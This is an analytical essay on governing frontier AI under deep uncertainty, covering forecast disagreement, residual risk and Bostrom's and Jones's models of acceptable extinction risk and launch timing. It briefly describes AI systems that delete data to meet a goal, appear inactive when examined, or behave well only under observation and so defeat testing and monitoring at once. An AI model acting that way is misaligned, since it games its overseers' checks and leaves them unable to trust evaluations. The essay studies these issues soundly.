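# Governing advanced AI under deep uncertainty: accepting residual risk or withholding development and deployment

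## Deep uncertainty, residual risk and what can be withheld

In governing advanced AI, companies, regulators and legislatures decide whether to build, use and release AI systems, and on what terms. The hardest decisions concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. No one can yet give agreed probabilities for what the next frontier models will be able to do, or for whether they will act as people intend. Decision-makers must still choose between accepting some residual risk and withholding development or deployment.

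In a hypothetical case, a developer has a new model that passes 96 of its 100 safety tests. In the other four, the model went beyond its instructions, and the engineers cannot explain why. When the board asks how likely a general release is to end in disaster, one team says one in a million and another says one in twenty. These estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, and neither team can show that the other is wrong. The model would earn a great deal of money and speed up useful research, and a competitor is a few months behind. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) describes the same predicament from a regulator's perspective: government scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, most researchers in the field think it is dangerous, and nobody can quantify the danger.

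### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished risk from uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. An insurer of ten thousand houses cannot tell which will burn but knows roughly how many will. "Uncertainty" covers cases where no such distribution is available, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. The developer's board faces uncertainty because nobody has a record of ten thousand earlier releases of comparable models.

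Knight did not think the distinction between risk and uncertainty always mattered for conduct. Someone who faces a single decision turns an opinion into odds and acts on them much as if they had been measured. The distinction does affect which remedies are available. An insurer gets rid of risk by pooling many cases so that losses and gains cancel out, and a sensible person treats most gambles as part of a long series. Knight made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. A catastrophe on the scale of a society falls under this exception because no later gamble could recover the loss.

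The term deep uncertainty comes from policy analysis. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of planning over decades, applies it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the system works, the probabilities to put into those models, or the value to place on the outcomes. This is wider than Knight's uncertainty, which concerns only the probabilities. Two officials could agree on every forecast about AI and still face deep uncertainty because they cannot agree on how to weigh a cure for a disease against a loss of human control.

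*Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, describes a level of uncertainty at which people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Ignorance goes further, because the future that matters is missing from the list. Knight also recognized that some events are so revolutionary, and so unexpected by everyone, that we can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment. The board in the example can name the dangers it fears, such as a cyberattack or a model that evades its operators, but neither team's estimates cover the dangers it has not thought of.

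Not every dispute is a case of deep uncertainty. If two engineers disagree about how much load a bridge will bear, a test can settle the matter. Uncertainty is deep when no available evidence, and no method that both sides accept, would resolve the disagreement. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, identifies differing points of view as only one of three sources. The others are the inherent limits to predicting complex systems and the fact that such systems keep changing, so that nobody ever understands them completely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in a standing panel's AI forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. If every panelist came to agree on the same central estimate, about half the spread would therefore remain.

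### Three things nobody knows

People who argue about AI risk are often uncertain about different things. One is capability, or what a system will be able to do. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute, which runs the panel just described, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had already made most of the progress the median expert expected over eight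 months.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and a very capable system may be well or poorly aligned. Tokson describes an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete the data as the quickest method. Another system learned to appear inactive when researchers were examining it. The second example is more troubling for the board in the opening case, because such behaviour would help a system pass more tests while making the results less reliable.

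Another open question is which human values should be used to judge the result. In the institute's survey, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next twenty years, and 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% of them expected both effects. Whether such a future is an improvement depends on how much a person cares about each effect, so better forecasting will not settle it. The survey also found that 57.5% of experts but only 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect overall. Different predictions and different values may each explain part of that gap, but their shares cannot be determined from the percentages alone.

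### How far apart the forecasts are

Current forecasts suggest that uncertainty about advanced AI remains deep even after people try to quantify it. The most aggressive forecasts come from a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

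If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the median year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying these probabilities gives, very roughly, a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction in other fields, gave a median of 2047.

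The two sets of forecasts describe slightly different events. The institute's AGI must be on sale, must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. These conditions would make the forecast date later, since a company could have such a system for some time before selling it cheaply. However, the AI Futures milestone demands more skill, because it requires AI to surpass top experts at virtually all tasks. The different definitions can explain some of the gap of more than twenty years, but I don't expect them to explain most of it.

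Timing also explains some of the difference. The institute's survey closed in May, and the evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues, a METR study of Anthropic, appeared on 5 November. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate on benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is the best inside view that any outsider has had. However, METR's team disagreed internally, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

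One group's forecasts have also shifted repeatedly within a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one author's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines, and another author lowered the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% because the higher figure felt overconfident. Less than three months later, the METR study implied a speed-up from AI that had less than a 4% chance of appearing so soon under even the group's most aggressive model. These revisions make any one date a poor basis for policy, even though revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice.

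Past accuracy gives a regulator only limited help in choosing which forecasters to follow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. These results are a reason to lean towards earlier dates than the panel gives, but such short-range results are weak evidence about a forecast for 2050, and company leaders have products to sell. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had shortened its estimates, but it judged none of the groups especially reliable.

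Official bodies have mostly declined to give a single numerical estimate. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which range from a plateau to acceleration. The OECD finds too little evidence to exclude any of them. Xavier also draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may fix poor rules in place and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

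Tokson argues that we can still estimate the probability of catastrophe from its parts: the chance that someone builds AI far beyond human ability, the chance that it is misaligned, and the chance that it then drives humanity to extinction. Each part has precedents, such as earlier leaps in AI or the effect of invasive species on native ones. He is right that the parts are easier to think about than the whole, but multiplying them also compounds any disagreement about them. People who reason correctly from different premises can therefore reach very different estimates. Giving each part 10% yields 0.1% overall, while giving each 50% yields 12.5%, which is 125 times as much.

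### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards have been applied. For example, the hazard, or potential source of harm, might be a model's ability to help an attacker break into a hospital network. To reduce the risk, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, screens users, and monitors what they do. Each safeguard prevents some of the harm, and the residual risk is the chance of harm that none of them prevents.

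Suppose a hazard without safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a serious incident, and three safeguards are added that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, the residual risk is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause defeats all three. The residual risk rises to about 1 in 9,100, eleven times as high, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. A model that behaves well only under observation could defeat training, testing and monitoring in this way, since all three rely on what people observe.

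Layering safeguards still helps, and Xavier recommends it because no single safeguard suffices. But layering cannot eliminate residual risk, because every safeguard sometimes fails and none is designed for a hazard that nobody has identified. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That upper limit would mean about 300 failures in a million uses, and the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. For a frontier model, people dispute both the initial hazard and the safeguards' failure rates, so there is no agreed estimate of the residual risk.

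A developer can remove the risk from one model by never building it, but the risks from other developers' models remain, as do the harms the unbuilt model might have helped prevent.

### What a developer can hold back, and what it can take back

Withholding means choosing not to take one of the several steps between an idea and a model that anyone can download. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own work, before or without releasing it. A limited release gives access to chosen customers or testers. A general release lets the public use the model, typically through an online service that the developer controls. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model itself.

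| Step | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the run; delete the weights | The know-how gained; any stolen copy |
| Internal deployment | Switch the model off | Code and research already produced, including work on successor models |
| Limited release | Cancel the chosen users' access | Harm already done; outputs that users have kept |
| General release | Withdraw the service | The same, across far more users, along with products built on the model |
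| Publishing weights | Almost nothing: later versions can stay private | Copies that anyone can run, alter and pass on |

The steps become harder to reverse down the table, except that internal deployment is harder to reverse than its position suggests. It limits the public's exposure to misuse, but switching off an internal model would not remove its contribution to the next one. The speed-up that METR measured came from models Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable of them reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, though such self-reports should be heavily discounted. Keeping a model internal does not guarantee that it stays secret either. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher,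 and maybe its weights.

Holding back is usually easier to reverse than going ahead, since a developer that keeps a model private in March can release it in June. Waiting therefore has option value, the extra worth of being able to change a choice after learning more. But the developer cannot recover the lost time, and a competitor may have used it.

Public debate often uses "pause" to mean a halt, a pause or pacing, though these differ greatly. A halt stops the development of more capable systems indefinitely. A pause ends after a set time or when a stated condition is met, such as an outside auditor confirming that new safeguards work. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".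 Lifland and colleagues want a pause or substantial pacing, and ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Restricted release differs from withholding development because it limits only who may use a finished model. Even if a company never releases a model to the public, it can keep working on the next one. It can restrict every model it makes and still develop models faster than before if it uses the restricted ones to help build their successors.

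## How much risk the expected benefits could justify

Withholding an AI system also withholds whatever good it would have done. The usual case for accepting some risk is therefore an expected-value argument. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the argument favors the choice with the higher total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to ask how high a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

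### Surgery and the go/no-go test

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many healthier years. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one some writers make with Russian roulette, where a person can stay safe by refusing to play. He thinks humanity is in the patient's position, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

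The comparison with heart surgery understates the uncertainty, because a surgeon knows how often the operation kills patients and nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

Bostrom's simplest model rests on six premises:

1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. He gets this from a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30.
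2. A successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
3. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.
4. The longer lives would go to everybody.
5. The right measure is the expected number of years left to people who already exist.
6. The choice is between launching now and never launching.

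Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone. Launching gives the average person 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing with probability x, while never launching gives 40 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

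The general formula uses yearly death rates. Let m₀ be the rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a success, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. When a death rate stays constant, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If the 60 years of life after success were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%. If they were only two-thirds as good, they would be worth no more than the present 40 years, and no risk would be acceptable.

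Two of the premises matter more than is apparent from the headline number. If only one person in ten received the longer life, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, even though the other nine would bear the risk and gain nothing. Bostrom leaves who benefits outside the paper's scope, except for differences that depend on timing. The third premise is that death is the worst outcome. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful version is good, the limit would fall to about 49%.

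### What moves the limit

The test values a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year of life now, which many people would not do. A discount rate reduces the value of each later year by a fixed percentage, and Bostrom uses 3% as his medium setting. People may also value each extra year less as their lives grow longer. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this by raising expected lifespan to the power 0.74, a figure from research in health economics. With that exponent, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a further 102 years, so the assumed caution is fairly mild.

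Bostrom mainly uses these adjustments to work out when to launch. Putting them into the choice between now and never gives these limits:

| Assumption | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Extra years lose value (power 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 15% |
| Discount and diminishing value together | 35% | 11% |

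Discounting has the largest effect on the limits because it removes nearly all the value of the later centuries. The 44% figure also depends on assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 years left but means many die much sooner. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, the discounted limit would be about 28%. None of the limits in the table is small by the standards of ordinary safety regulation, but the lower ones are within the range over which AI experts disagree.

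People also differ in what they stand to lose. Suppose success adds 20 years to every person's remaining life. Someone with 5 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 80%, while someone with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that this holds for the poor even though poor countries have younger populations, because their youth narrows the gap in average remaining life but still leaves people in rich countries with more years ahead.

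A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom finds that this usually favours launching sooner, since the worst-off have less to lose and less time to wait. The result depends on how lifespan affects who counts as worse off. If having few years left makes someone worse off, the old get more weight, which strengthens the case for speed. Counting total lifespan has a similar effect in wealthy countries, where he expects people around 80 to end up with the shortest lives. Counting the years someone has already lived favours the young, but Bostrom rejects that measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose available, and sees no reason to prefer the younger one.

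He also considers the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. This view would favour a significantly later launch. He answers that people undervalue late life because it now tends to bring illness and loneliness, and he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the life they have left, but it provides little evidence about the value of living for a thousand years.

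### Counting people who do not yet exist

The argument so far has considered only the interests of people who already exist, which makes it person-affecting. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. On this view, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it prevents all later lives.

Suppose 8 billion people will be alive at any one time for the next million years, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. That future contains 8,000 trillion years of life. Giving everyone alive today 1,400 years instead of 40 would add about 11 trillion years. If the extra years are the only benefit, the extinction risk must be below about 0.14% for launching now to be better than never launching. Under the person-affecting test, launching now was better at any risk below 97%.

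On this view, delay loses very little value. Bostrom describes his 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste", as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss. If humanity has a billion equally good years ahead, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of them. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore outweigh any shorter delay. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects giving extinction risk extraordinary moral weight and identifies Bostrom's essay as the intellectual foundation for doing so.

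The impersonal view can also justify a high risk. The 0.14% limit assumes that humanity would last just as long without superintelligence and that successful superintelligence would not benefit later generations. If the future without superintelligence were worth only half as much as the future with it, the expected benefits would justify a risk of up to 50% in a now-or-never choice. The limit is strictest when people can launch later at a lower risk.

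### Jones's growth model

In his 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones considers higher living standards as well as longer lives. The figures below come from that version, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In his first model, a planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

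The planner keeps the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so the value today is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops the AI when the value reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so raising it from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in living standards. When γ is 2, the value of life rises linearly with consumption, and a 57% increase is enough. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much utility even infinite wealth could provide.

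Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction at launch, and asks for the highest chance the planner would accept. The first three results in the table come from the first model and the last two from the second:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted | One-off limit, 10% growth | One-off limit if AI also halves the death rate |
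|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Curvature therefore changes the tolerable risk by a factor of more than fifteen. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% has a similarly large effect, because the planner then never starts the AI at any of these curvatures. The planner's decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, where 10% growth divided by the risk equals 6. With present evidence, nobody could tell a yearly extinction risk of 1% from one of 2%.

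The last column explains much of the gap between Jones and Bostrom. Longer lives offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra wealth soon brings little benefit. If γ is 2 and AI only makes people richer, the limit is 4.9%. If the disaster the hypothetical board feared were extinction, the estimate of one in a million would be below this limit and the estimate of one in twenty just above it. If success would also raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, both estimates would be well below the new limit.

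Jones's planner counts future generations at a discount. Reducing the discount lowers the limit on acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, even if AI delivers infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%. The birth rate is fixed in this version, so lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth, which a planner who cares about the far future values very highly. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept either the 91.2% or the 50% limit.

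### Objections to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns whose interests count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the focus on people alive today single-minded and out of character for Bostrom. He also notes that some versions of the model recommend launching immediately at a 95% risk of doom if waiting would not make the launch safer. A 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives 70 expected years, more than the 40 expected without a launch.

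Other critics argue that the model is also wrong about existing people, many of whom want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom has replied that the person-affecting view is not his all-things-considered position. He considers it one part of a more plausible whole and worth working out separately. He also thinks it describes politics better than the impersonal view does, because voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He adds that people love their parents and grandparents as well as their children, which is a reason to launch earlier.

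These replies justify studying the view, but they do not make the 97% figure a good guide to what people want. People can care much less about future generations than about the living without being indifferent to extinction. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The 97% limit then falls only to 91%, but the 33% limit falls to 12.5%. Some concern for the future is therefore compatible with accepting high risk if success brings lives of 1,400 years, but mostly not if the benefits are more modest.

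A second objection is that superintelligence may not be the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom accepts in his paper that an anti-ageing breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably. In reply, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. He added that such progress has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He did not estimate the probability of a breakthrough in either the paper or the reply. This omission matters less for the go/no-go test than the critics suggest. A 10% chance of people reaching 1,400 years by other means would lower the limit from 97% to 87%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

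The most serious objection is to adding up lives. A footnote in Bostrom lets the risk be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. By that measure, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to continue humanity.

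Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He argued that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected results match. The lottery would also leave survivors and victims with radically unequal lives. Both distinctions are reasonable, but accepting them means that expected life-years cannot settle the matter. His more elaborate models have the same problem. Under one of them, a developer would launch with a 32% risk remaining if the risk started at 50% and fell by 5% a year. A developer that launches at such a risk is also doing more than letting technology advance, which raises the question of whether the people exposed have consented.

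Jones mentions a related limitation of his model, which treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction because each individual faces the same odds of dying either way. He notes that many people judge extinction to be worse, and that accounting for this could lower his limits on acceptable risk.

### When unsure which moral view is right

Someone who finds both views partly convincing can maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under every moral view, weighting the scores by their confidence in each view, and choosing the option with the highest total. On the person-affecting view, a launch with a 10% extinction risk gains 1,220 expected years for each of 8 billion people, almost 10 trillion years in all. On the impersonal view, with the million-year future described above, it loses about 790 trillion. By this method,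 anyone with more than about 1.2% confidence in the impersonal view should refuse to launch.

This result comes almost entirely from the size of the imagined future. It also depends on a life-year having the same moral value under both views, and philosophers dispute whether value can be compared across views in this way. People will disagree about whether it is reckless or prudent to let a view held with 2% confidence override one held with 98%.

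The alternative is a moral parliament, which Bostrom invoked when he said that the person-affecting view might be one caucus among several. Each view gets delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. Suppose the person-affecting side holds 90% of the seats, and five years of safety work would halve the extinction risk from 10% to 5%. At current death rates in Bostrom's model, the majority would lose about 80 of the 1,260 years they could expect from an immediate launch. The minority would give up five years of a million-year future but raise the chance of having it from 90% to 95%.

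A delay would therefore help the minority a lot and harm the majority fairly little. In exchange for it, the minority could offer its votes on something the majority cares about more, such as funding for research on ageing. A likely bargain is to spend the five years on safety and then launch, even though a 5% risk is far above the minority's own limit. But the outcome depends on the parliament's rules, and philosophers have not agreed on any. If the parliament voted without bargaining, the majority would launch at once.

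## Whether to wait: timing, learning and irreversible steps

The bargain in the moral parliament assumed that five years of safety work would halve the risk. How long a launch is worth delaying depends on how fast the risk falls, what else can go wrong in the meantime, and whether anyone learns enough to change the decision.

### Trading one risk for another

Waiting exposes people to state risk, the ongoing yearly risk of remaining in the present situation, while launching exposes them to transition risk, the one-off risk of catastrophe from introducing a new kind of system. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Binder (2021). In the model, humanity has a constant chance L each year of going extinct from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. A successful superintelligence would end that danger permanently, and a failed one would cause extinction. Safety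 research lowers the launch risk R at a rate D a year, and the only aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival.

Humanity survives t years of waiting with probability e^(−Lt). If the launch risk starts at R₀, launching at time t gives an overall chance of success of

P(t) = e^(−Lt) × (1 − R₀e^(−Dt)).

A short further delay removes a share D of the remaining launch risk, which adds D × R to the chance of success. It also adds an extinction risk of L. That risk only matters in the cases where the launch would have worked, so it costs L × (1 − R). At the best moment to launch, the gain equals the cost:

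D × R = L × (1 − R), which means R = L/(L + D).

Humanity should wait while the launch risk is above this level. If D is 10% and L is 0.1%, the level is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If L is 1%, it is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. Starting from a launch risk of 20%, humanity should wait about 30 years if L is 0.1% and about 8 years if L is 1%. If safety research makes no progress, D is zero and the formula implies launching immediately at any risk short of certain failure, because a constant yearly risk would eventually kill everyone anyway.

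An actor that fears for its own survival will launch too early. Suppose a government thinks war has a 1% chance of destroying it each year, while humanity's annual chance of extinction is only 0.1%. If the government uses the 1% figure in the formula, it launches when the risk of launching has fallen to 9%, about 22 years before the best date for humanity. With a starting risk of 20%, this lowers humanity's chance of survival from 96% to 90%.

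Sharing safety research could even backfire in such a world. If a new technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the threatened government would launch at once, at about eight times the level of risk that would be right for humanity. Without the technique, it would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9%. The technique therefore does net harm only if those three years would have brought something better, such as an agreement that stopped the launch.

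### Counting the deaths during a delay

Bostrom's timing model has almost the same structure, but its yearly cost of waiting is the death rate of people now alive. His go/no-go test compared launching now with never launching, and gave a limit of 97%. Once people can choose a date, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk equals

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

As before, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%), and m₁ is the rate after a success (about 0.07%). The launch risk falls continuously at a yearly rate r, which is 10.5% if the risk drops by a tenth over a year. The launch levels below come from the formula, and the waiting times come from Bostrom.

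| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

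Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of the population dies. If it falls by 90% a year, nearly all the risk is gone within two years, so waiting longer gains little. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits. However, people face a 50% risk at launch when progress is slow and a 1% risk when it is fast.

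These waiting times give every future year equal weight. With Bostrom's 3% discount rate, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is again the best choice. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, at the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching while the risk is above 34%, because waiting improves people's chances of reaching that life.

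Bostrom's planner behaves much like the threatened government, except that the whole present generation is afraid of dying. Starting from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this planner launches after eight months, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Binder's rule, with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, means waiting about 30 years, until the risk is 1%. At Bostrom's death rate, 53% of the people now alive would die during those 30 years. The waiting times differ because Bostrom's planner considers only people now alive, while Binder's rule is based only on whether humanity survives.

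One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The objection is serious, because the formula implies that people with higher death rates than ours should have accepted an even higher risk.

### Why the best pause might come late

The analysis so far assumes that risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom instead expects a burst of safety progress once the system exists, because researchers could then study it directly. They could run it under tight restrictions, test how it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

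In one of his eight scenarios, the launch risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A risk of 20% would fall to 14% in under four months, to 10% after 16 months, and to only 8% after another five years. When the calculation includes discounting, a better life afterwards and diminishing value, the best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

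Those pauses end exactly when Bostrom's assumed phases end, so their lengths mostly reflect his guesses about when progress slows. They also leave a lot of risk. Someone who starts at 50% risk and pauses for 1.3 years still launches with a 26% risk.

Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, the system is five years away, and safety improves by only 5% a year until it arrives. A planner facing a 20% or 50% risk who could have the system immediately would do best to take it and then pause for 1.3 years. At a risk of 80%, the planner would not hurry at all.

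The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, which is plausible but unmeasured. METR's study of Anthropic found that AI was helping the company improve its models faster. Safety work might speed up too, but the systems researchers were trying to control would also be changing faster. The model also places all the danger from AI at launch. But using an untested system for safety research is internal deployment, so some of the launch risk would arrive during the pause.

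The world could also become more dangerous once such systems are close. If the death rate doubled when the system became available, the best pause at a 20% risk would shorten from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine had instead already cut the death rate to the level a successful superintelligence would achieve, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

### A policy instead of a date

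A planner who knew the risk and its rate of decline could choose a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, the planner lacks this knowledge. The system's initial launch risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven values equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk in phases, as before. Each time this work cuts the remaining risk by another 20%, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with probability equal to its current risk.

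With a burst of 70% a year, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. The planner's estimate drops to 24% after a pass and rises to 64% after a failure. The tests are much better at exposing very risky systems than at distinguishing between fairly safe ones. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so telling them apart would take many tests.

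Bostrom calculated the best response to each possible sequence of test results. In the scenario with the 16-month burst and slow progress afterwards, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% risk, 4.9 years for one that started at 50%, and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, responding to test results lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

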